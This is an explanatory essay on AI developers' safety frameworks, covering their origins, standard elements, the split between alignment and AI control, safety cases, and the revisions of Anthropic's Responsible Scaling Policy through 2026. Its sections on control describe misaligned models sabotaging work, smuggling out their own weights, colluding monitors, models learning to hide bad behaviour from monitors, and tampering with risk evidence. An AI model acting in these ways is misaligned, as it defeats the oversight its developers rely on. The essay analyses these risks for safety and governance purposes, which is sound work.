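# Safety frameworks of AI developers: how they are structured and how they divide the work between alignment and control

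## What a safety framework contains, and how alignment differs from control

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which abilities of its most capable models could lead to severe harm, how it will test for those abilities, and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) described the harm as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

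Harm on that scale could result from people misusing a model, or from a model acting against the intentions of the people who built it and use it. Developers rely on alignment and control to guard against harm from a model's own behaviour. Alignment aims to make a model behave as its developer intends and stay responsive to human oversight. Control limits the harm if the model is misaligned anyway, mainly by monitoring what it does and restricting what it can access.

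### How companies came to write them

The idea comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was still called ARC Evals in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argues that people who want a moratorium because AI could be extremely dangerous can still agree with people who think it is too early to worry on what a developer should do if tests find a dangerous ability. They can agree in advance to an if-then commitment, which is a promise that if a model reaches a stated level of ability, a named safeguard or a halt will follow. Sceptics lose nothing by agreeing if the ability never appears, because development continues.

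All of this depends on accurate evaluations, as METR noted in a post that also called the science of such evaluations very new. METR would not promise that anyone could build tests that catch the early warning signs without constant false alarms.

Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with the approach behind it. The policy covered both misuse of models and destruction caused by models acting on their own. It implied that the company would temporarily pause training if its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures. At the British AI safety summit that autumn, Anthropic explained that AI needs such a protocol, unlike most industries, because developers learn much of what a new model can do only after they have trained it.

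METR did not expect voluntary promises to contain the risk and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. It also recognized that a cautious company might stop while a careless one rushed ahead, so it allowed an exception. In some scenarios, a developer might continue if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own development was no longer safe.

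On 21 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company that had not yet published a safety framework promised to do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

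The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, contain eight numbered paragraphs. Companies commit to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also commit to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduce it, and to describe how they will stay below those thresholds. If they cannot reduce the risk enough, they will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The remaining paragraphs cover investment in better methods, internal responsibility, public transparency and the role of outsiders.

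The text is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. A company may define these thresholds by a model's abilities, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use. However, the text requires that it should be possible to assess whether a company has crossed its own threshold.

Four more companies joined later. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, ten of the original sixteen had published the kind of framework they promised by December 2025. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not. IBM had instead summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

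### One invented model, from threat to decision

*Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, divides a framework into five parts: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models against them, reducing the risks, and governing the whole process. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine elements and counts how many of twelve published frameworks contain each. METR made the count in March 2025 and again in December.

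| Element | What the developer sets out | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards | 9 | 9 |
| Weight security | Protection of the model's files against theft | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse of a model in use | 11 | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When it will hold back or withdraw a model | 8 | 9 |
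| Halting development | When it will stop training | 7 | 8 |
| Elicitation | How tests bring out a model's full ability | 7 | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often it tests | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | Who checks that the company follows the framework | 10 | 12 |
| Updating | How it revises the framework | 12 | 12 |

These counts predate the 2026 revisions. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, and the index in METR's *Published company policies* has since added version 3.0, from February 2026, and several later versions up to 3.4. The counts also don't measure strictness. METR credits both Microsoft and xAI under halting deployment. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk, while xAI's entry consists of test scores, including a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test of whether a model gives false answers under pressure.

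An example makes it easier to see how the elements fit together. A developer is halfway through training Heron, a hypothetical model.

Work on Heron starts with a threat model, a plausible path from one of Heron's capabilities to a catastrophe. On one such path, Heron's instruction enables a person with basic training in biology to make a dangerous pathogen that they could not make alone. METR found that the most common threats were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the point on the path at which it would have to act. For example, the threshold might be that Heron gives a novice substantially more help than a search engine would.

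A model's abilities are a proxy for the risk it poses, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. The chance of an attack also depends on who wants to carry one out and what other obstacles they face, and the same ability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that only vetted laboratories can use. Developers use this proxy anyway, presumably because they can test abilities before release but have no comparable way to measure the likelihood of an attack. There is also no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk, according to a footnote in the March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

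The next component is testing. If Heron has already learned to refuse questions about pathogens, a tester who simply asks them will learn nothing about what the model knows. Elicitation means getting past such refusals, for instance by testing a version without the refusal training and giving it good tools and instructions, so that the result does not understate the model's ability. Only seven of the twelve frameworks cover elicitation, which is odd, because a developer whose tests understate a model's ability may not notice that the model has crossed a threshold. If the developer tests Heron only just before release, its staff may have been using a dangerous model for months, and a thief could have taken it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests assessments during training as well, for example at every doubling, quadrupling or sixfold increase in relevant capabilities.

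If Heron crosses the threshold, the developer needs both weight security and safeguards on deployment. Weight security prevents others from copying the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Safeguards on deployment include refusal training, automatic screening of conversations and checks on who the users are. Weight security comes first because these safeguards work only as long as the developer alone holds the weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run Heron on their own machines and retrain it until it no longer refuses.

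METR's original post describes nearly the same case and sets a separate halt for each protection that is missing. If the developer cannot prevent users from getting help with a biological weapon, it does not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot protect the weights from theft, it secures them as well as it can and develops no further models with such abilities until its security is good enough. Withholding Heron from the public would not stop a thief, because the weights exist even if the product is never released. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, makes the same division in its framework, restricting deployment when deployment safeguards fall short and pausing development when security does.

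When only a handful of frameworks had been published, the Frontier Model Forum reported in its brief that all of them contained a commitment to restrict development or deployment. As more companies wrote frameworks, the commitment was no longer in all of them.

Accountability provisions are meant to ensure that someone makes the decision about Heron and that someone else can check it. The developer will also learn things from Heron that its framework did not foresee. Revising the framework is reasonable in such a young field, but a company can also use revision to weaken a promise that has become inconvenient. In a 2023 post, METR asked that changes be neither rushed nor opaque. All twelve frameworks in the December count provide for their own revision, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

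### Alignment and control

So far, Heron has been dangerous only when a user meant to do harm. Now suppose the developer's engineers give it access to the company's code and let it run experiments overnight. This is internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff, often before any public release. The engineers mean no harm, so the remaining worry is that Heron might do harm on its own.

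Developers have been slower to cover this worry in their frameworks than misuse. In METR's December comparison, only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI list misalignment or loss of control as a separate threat, though others cover related risks under headings such as autonomous replication or advanced autonomy. The Frontier Model Forum said every framework should cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, but saw no broad consensus on which other risks to include.

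Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides defences into two levels. Model-level defences change the model itself, with the aim of producing an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developer intends. System-level defences, or "AI control", surround the model and limit the harm if training has failed.

On this account, alignment begins with the problem of judging a model's work. Once a model knows more than the person grading it, the grader may accept a wrong answer as right. One proposed remedy has two copies of the model look for faults in each other's answers before a human judge, who can then penalise flaws that would otherwise go unnoticed. The developer trains the model on these judgements, and also has to look for situations in which the model still goes wrong and train on those, since a model that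 behaves well on familiar tasks may not do so on new ones.

Control assumes that the model may not be aligned. Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who has a building pass but whom the company cannot vouch for. The developer gives the model access only to what its task requires, runs it in an isolated environment and keeps logs. Because models tend to do narrower jobs than employees, the developer can restrict their permissions more tightly. An inexpensive monitoring system checks everything and passes suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable and more expensive one.

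Control is easily confused with related ideas such as human oversight, which is broader. Oversight includes grading a model's answers in training, which belongs to alignment, and approving its actions in use. An approval step counts as control only if it would still limit the damage if the model were working against it. An engineer who approves Heron's changes by relying on Heron's own summaries is overseeing it, but the approval would not stop a harmful change that a summary misdescribed.

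Ordinary security controls keep out people such as thieves, hackers and staff without permission. They share many tools with AI control, and the two merge when the party taking a model's weights could be the model itself, a possibility METR noted as early as 2023. "Loss of control" is an outcome in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. If a monitor misses Heron deleting a database, AI control has failed, but people haven't lost control of Heron in this larger sense because the engineers can still switch it off.

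Some measures combine alignment and control. For example, a developer can train a model to check with its user before any important and irreversible action. This is alignment because it works through training, but it also gives people more chances to intervene.

### Why misuse calls for other safeguards

Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment by asking who the adversary is. In misuse, it is the user, who instructs the model to do harm that the developer does not want. In misalignment, it is the model, which "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly, to include even a bias that the model could not put into words but that researchers could detect in its internal workings. They classify harm that the model could not have foreseen as a mistake. For example, an agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because nobody told it that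 the line needed repair.

The model can help defend against misuse. Heron's refusals protect the public from a would-be poisoner because Heron reliably does what its developer trained it to do. If training has produced a misaligned model, that model's refusals are poor protection, and so are checks on users when the users are honest engineers. Access restrictions are used against both risks, but they limit who can use the model in cases of misuse and which resources it can access in cases of misalignment.

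The tests differ in the same way. To test safeguards against misuse, a red team (testers who play the attacker) poses as a malicious customer and tries to extract dangerous help. In a control evaluation, the red team prompts or retrains the model to attempt a harmless proxy for real damage, and the developer observes how far the model gets. A company could do very well on misuse tests without having run a control evaluation.

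The difference between misuse and misalignment matters most in internal deployment. A company that keeps a model from the public removes most of its possible misusers, but it may also give the model its widest access to code, computers and the next model in training. Shah and colleagues would apply the safeguards for both risks to cases that combine them, such as a misaligned model that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights.

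### How the two kinds of work combine

A little arithmetic, with invented numbers throughout, shows what a developer gains from having both. For one deployment of a model over one year, write:

expected harm = chance of a harmful attempt × chance that nothing stops it × size of the harm

Alignment lowers the chance that a model attempts something harmful, and control lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose the chance of an attempt is 2 per cent, the chance that nothing stops it is 10 per cent, and a successful attempt would cause 500 million dollars of harm. The expected harm is 0.02 × 0.10 × 500 million, or 1 million dollars. Training that halves the chance of an attempt would reduce this to 500,000 dollars, and so would monitoring that halves the chance of missing one. By this calculation, the developer might as well choose whichever is cheaper.

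The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. The middle term should be the chance that nothing stops an attempt *given that the model makes one*, which can be far higher than the average. Suppose the developer runs a hundred deployments. In ninety, the training went as planned. In the other ten, it left a fault in the model, and the monitor, which the developer built from the same model, shares the fault.

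| Deployments | Share | Chance of an attempt | Chance that nothing stops it | All three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training went as planned | 90% | 1% | 5% | 0.045% |
| Model and monitor share a fault | 10% | 11% | 55% | 0.605% |
| All deployments | 100% | 2% (average) | 10% (average) | 0.65% (sum) |

The averages are still 2 and 10 per cent, but the chance that an attempt happens and succeeds is now 0.65 per cent, not the 0.2 per cent that multiplying the averages gave. The expected harm rises from 1 million dollars to 3.25 million. In general, the chance of a joint failure is the product of the two chances plus their covariance, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. Here the covariance is 0.45 percentage points, more than twice the product. If every attempt happens where the safeguards do not work, control does not reduce the expected harm, which is then 10 million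 dollars.

Averages also mislead developers about which repairs are worth making. If the developer perfects its monitor for the ninety healthy deployments, so that it misses nothing there, the average miss rate falls from 10 to 5.5 per cent. Expected harm falls by only about 7 per cent, because nearly all of it comes from the other ten deployments.

There are reasons to expect alignment and control to fail together. Shah and colleagues warn that AI monitors may themselves be misaligned and choose not to report what they see, which they call collusion. They also caution against using a monitor's verdicts to train the model it watches. The model may then learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it, in which case an attempt to improve alignment would directly weaken control. The amount of harm may also vary, since a model can misbehave for longer if nobody detects it.

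### Making the argument: safety cases

A developer that wants to use a model despite these doubts needs a safety case, not just a list of safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The argument applies only to that setting, so one that holds for Heron as a public chatbot may fail for Heron with overnight access to the company's code.

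Shah and colleagues distinguish four kinds of safety argument for misalignment. A case from inability is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried, which tests of dangerous abilities can support. A case from supervision is the control argument: if the model did something harmful, the developer would notice and step in before the harm occurred. Control evaluations provide the evidence, and the argument must account for the possibility that the monitors collude. A case from incentives is the alignment argument, which uses the training process as a reason to think that the model pursues the intended goal. Its weakness is that nobody knows how to show that training prepared the model for every situation it may meet. A case from understanding would require examining the finished model closely enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues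 judged the field to be far from making such a case.

Inability is the most convenient of these arguments, because a developer who can show that a model is unable to do serious damage doesn't have to show that it is aligned or that the monitors work. Shah and colleagues thought this argument was appropriate for the models of the time but warned that it might stop applying soon. Once a model can do serious damage, its developer has to argue that the model will not try, that somebody would stop it, or both. A developer who argues both also needs some evidence that the two protections would not fail at the same time.

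## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from fixed conditions to goals and risk reports

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Up to version 2.2, the policy matched each dangerous ability with a set of safeguards, and Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model that lacked them. Version 3.0, from February 2026, kept the idea of thresholds but dropped most of these conditions. Anthropic now publishes goals for its safety work and regular reports on the risk from its models.

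In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The policy's old design would have required the company to do far more in response than the new one does.

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined an AI Safety Level (ASL) as a set of safeguards made up of a deployment standard, which covered misuse of a model by customers or staff, and a security standard, which covered theft of its weights. Every model had to meet ASL-2, which required security that could stop most opportunistic thieves. At ASL-3, the deployment safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the security had to stop attackers other than states.

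Four capability thresholds determined when Anthropic had to move up a level. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "AI R&D" for AI research and development.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security |
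| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state programme | ASL-4 deployment and security expected |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and a written case on misalignment |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI | At least ASL-4 security; a written case on misalignment expected |

Anthropic first compared a new model with the last one it had tested thoroughly. It ran the full tests if the new model had at least four times the effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. If the company could not show that the model was well short of a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. It then had to add the ASL-3 safeguards, check that they worked, and test the model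 again to confirm that it didn't need ASL-4.

Anthropic opened the policy by calling it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But if Anthropic needed ASL-3 safeguards and could not introduce them immediately, it could use other measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. It also left most of the details of ASL-4 to a future update.

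Most of these safeguards deal with misuse and theft. Only those for the AI research thresholds address misalignment. There, Anthropic promised an "affirmative case", a kind of safety case that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. As evidence, it could use the limits of the model's abilities, the results of its alignment work, and control measures such as monitoring.

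### The shortfalls of October 2024

When Anthropic issued version 2.0 on 15 October 2024, it also reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the full letter of its rules:

- It had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
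- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, it had not designed the tests to show a sixfold safety margin between the model and the threshold, as the policy specified.

Anthropic judged that none of this had more than minimally increased the risk from its models. The three days hardly matter. The weak elicitation is more worrying, although Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models' capabilities.

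In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded partly by rewriting the rule. It lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months, clarified the passage about the placeholder tasks, and replaced the sixfold margin with a request for informal estimates, arguing that nobody could yet measure such a margin with confidence. In the fourth case, the elicitation problem, it responded by tracking the gaps systematically. These choices are defensible, and Anthropic disclosed the problems itself. But one of the two lessons it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility, and sixteen months later it made them much more flexible still.

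### Version 3.0

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective from 24 February, removed AI R&D-4 and the promise to write an affirmative case at that level. It has a single threshold for AI research, set at roughly the old AI R&D-5.

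The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what the company thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
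| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses and advise policymakers on detection | The same argument for well-resourced groups |
| Opportunities for high-stakes sabotage by a model | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially likelier |
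| Automated research in key fields, including AI | Security research, complete logs of critical development work, alignment assessments, better red-teaming and risk reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious employees and models with dangerous goals |

Anthropic promises to work towards the right-hand column but "cannot commit" to following it unilaterally. This affects security most. For novel weapons and automated research, Anthropic thinks developers would probably need the research organisation RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to stop states from stealing the model weights. Anthropic required this sort of security of itself in version 2.2, under the name ASL-4, but now only recommends it to the industry.

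The policy gives more space to misalignment than before. For the sabotage threshold, Anthropic lists the evidence a developer might need as models improve: restrictions and code review that limit what a model could sabotage, tests showing that it cannot sabotage anything unnoticed, monitoring of its use inside the company, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive. This evidence combines control, inability and alignment arguments. At the research threshold, Anthropic's own plan includes a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic also warns that AI systems may by then be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment, so a misaligned model could tamper with the evidence.

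The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them ambitious but achievable, and says they are not hard commitments. The company may change the goals, though it will try not to lower one just because it has failed to reach it.

**Risk reports** appear every three to six months and cover every publicly deployed model, as well as any internal model that poses significant further risk. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. A report does not block a release by itself. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models are already dangerous, it must acknowledge that the absolute risk is high and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board. Otherwise,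 the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the decision.

Anthropic must get external review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that an outside reader could not judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable once it has crossed the automated research threshold. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost unredacted report and publish their own assessment, including whether the redactions were reasonable.

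The governance rules are similar to the earlier ones. Staff can report violations anonymously, an outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, and no contract may stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the promise to stop. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument for safety. If it has strong evidence that all of its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. The appendix contains no commitment for a close race against a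 competitor with weak safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi considered such a race the most likely situation.

### One goal from start to finish

One of the Roadmap's goals, for example, is to improve Anthropic's internal red-teaming. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set this goal on 19 February 2026, with a target date of 1 January 2027. It already ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards. It wanted its own testers to become at least as good as the hundreds of bounty participants combined at getting around the automatic filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.

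The test was a written report on whether the internal findings were together more substantial than those from the bounty. Anthropic chose to make this assessment itself. It then built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September 2026. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early, and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October.

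A bounty is a reasonable standard of comparison because the participants are outsiders with a financial reason to find faults. The goal is also specific enough that Anthropic could clearly have missed it. However, deciding what counts as "more substantial in aggregate" takes a lot of judgment, since a few serious findings have to be weighed against many small ones, and Anthropic was judging its own goal. The comparison also doesn't show how the filters would hold up against a state with a large team, which was the adversary Anthropic had in mind when it explained why the goal mattered.

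This goal concerns misuse. According to Thezvi's summary of the Roadmap, the rest of the February schedule consisted of automated investigation of attacks and progress towards "eyes on everything" by January 2027, and a general improvement in security by July 2027. Anthropic expected to have achieved most of its goals by the time AI could automate research, which it thought might happen as soon as early 2027.

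### How the thresholds changed

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.2, in April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. The more important changes redefined two thresholds.

In version 3.0, a model crossed the automated research threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers weren't sure whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. The two can differ a lot, since a team that writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for its experiments to finish. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that the threshold referred to the rate of progress.

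Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
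2. It is plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that if the trend continues, progress will probably accelerate further.

Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and better algorithms make that power three times as effective. Effective computing power then grows ninefold (3 × 3). Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, and because the gains multiply, the increase for that year is 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

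Version 3.4 also settles a case that earlier versions left open. If progress would have slowed to half its usual rate, but AI tools bring it back to normal, Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, even though the tools have doubled the pace. This is because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady overall rate may stay steady. This clarification makes the threshold harder to reach, while the words "or expect" make it easier, because Anthropic can declare it met before any existing model qualifies.

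The threshold for novel weapons changed in version 3.3, in May. In version 3.0, a model had to give significant help to capable groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, in making weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Under the new definition, the model has to substitute for scarce expertise. It would meet the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. This ability is narrower than the one in version 3.0 and easier to test. The potential damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

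Anthropic had promised to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, but version 3.4 reduced this to at least 200 employees. The rest receive a version with few redactions, and the public version must disclose each redaction. Anthropic said it made the change because the material is sensitive and the company has grown. However, it relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer of them can now compare it with the full report.

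### What Anthropic activated in November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. On the eve of the listing, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's Swedish article *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The article does not specify which part, but Anthropic's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission suggest it was the automated research threshold.

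In an earlier version of the prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amendment filed on 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company said it had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

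A few days earlier, on 5 November, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had examined confidential material, much of which Anthropic did not allow it to publish. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

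The estimate is just short of a doubling, and its interval includes values above and below a doubling, so the estimate alone could not show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that the acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The same post quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' assessment and the policy and thought that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

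Under version 3.4, the plans in the last row of the table above apply once the threshold is met: ambitious security research, "eyes on everything", systematic alignment assessments, stronger red-teaming and reviewed risk reports. Anthropic had already been working on all of these. It had launched the security research projects by April and met the red-teaming goal in October. The target dates for several other goals were still months away, so the threshold was met earlier than the schedule had allowed for.

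It is less clear whether the announcement makes outside review compulsory. The review rule applies to reports that cover a highly capable *model*, and Anthropic based its announcement on models it did not yet have. The compulsory delay in the appendix on competitors also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but only if no competitor is close behind.

Anthropic may change the policy again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that, in the earlier filing, the company did not expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight, and was considering an update to preserve human control over their development.

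### The dispute over the dropped pause

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause mainly because of a collective action problem. If one company pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research. In version 3.0, Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

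Another reason for the change was honesty. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because doing so would bring heavy burdens and perhaps a halt. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, Williams and Freund find this argument persuasive. They at first disliked the change but came to defend it with reservations. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they thought it better for a company to be open about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep. They also noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard, and they valued the new risk reports, especially because these cover internal models.

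Much of their defence rests on a footnote in the old policy. In the first version, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless and clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could loosen them if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so every promise was conditional. Williams and Freund describe version 3.0 as a change of starting point, in which Anthropic no longer begins with strong safeguards that it can lower if competitors do not keep up, but with weaker ones that it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

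But they also expected the change to make it more likely that Anthropic would deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, whereas admitting high risk in a report while justifying deployment would not have the same effect.

Thezvi charges that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The blogger argues that the AI Safety Levels existed to make the company do what it had agreed even when that became expensive, or at least admit that it hadn't. Under version 3.0, Anthropic need only produce a "strong argument", and it decides for itself whether the argument is strong. The blogger also complains that none of the safeguards at the research threshold addresses its central danger, that abilities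 might increase faster than anyone can respond.

The footnote is only a partial answer to this charge. It shows that the promise was never absolute, but Anthropic put the promise in the first sentence of the policy and the exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund accept that many people took the commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Anthropic had also said that if it used the exception, it would invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the American government. In February 2026 it removed the rule instead of invoking the exception against a particular competitor, while acknowledging that the situation it feared had not arisen. People who had relied on the old wording have a fair complaint, even if the new policy is more realistic.

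### A delay that no rule required

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next model's pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said explicitly that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, the company will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

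*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

Nothing in version 3.4 obliged Anthropic to delay. The clause about having a clear lead hardly applies, because Amodei described the leading American developers as often only a few months apart. Anthropic had only kept the freedom to pause, which it made explicit in version 3.1. In the current text, it promises to "strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment applies.

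The delay counts against the fear that Anthropic would never stop once it had dropped the promise. The company slowed down under a policy that did not require it to, which is more than Williams and Freund had expected of it under the old one. But the delay also weakens Anthropic's argument that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because nine months after making it, the company delayed alone, in a close race, and accepted the drawbacks. The argument and the delay are compatible if only long pauses are dangerous. Amodei (2026) takes roughly this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants to slow it down.

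Version 2.2 would have set a much harder condition. Anthropic could not have trained or deployed a model at AI R&D-5 until it had security good enough to keep out states, and probably an affirmative case on misalignment as well, unless it used the exception for competitors. The comparison isn't exact, since the wording of the threshold has changed and Anthropic declared it met based on future models. Even so, the present delay will end when Anthropic is satisfied, rather than when it meets a stated standard of security, as the old policy would have required.

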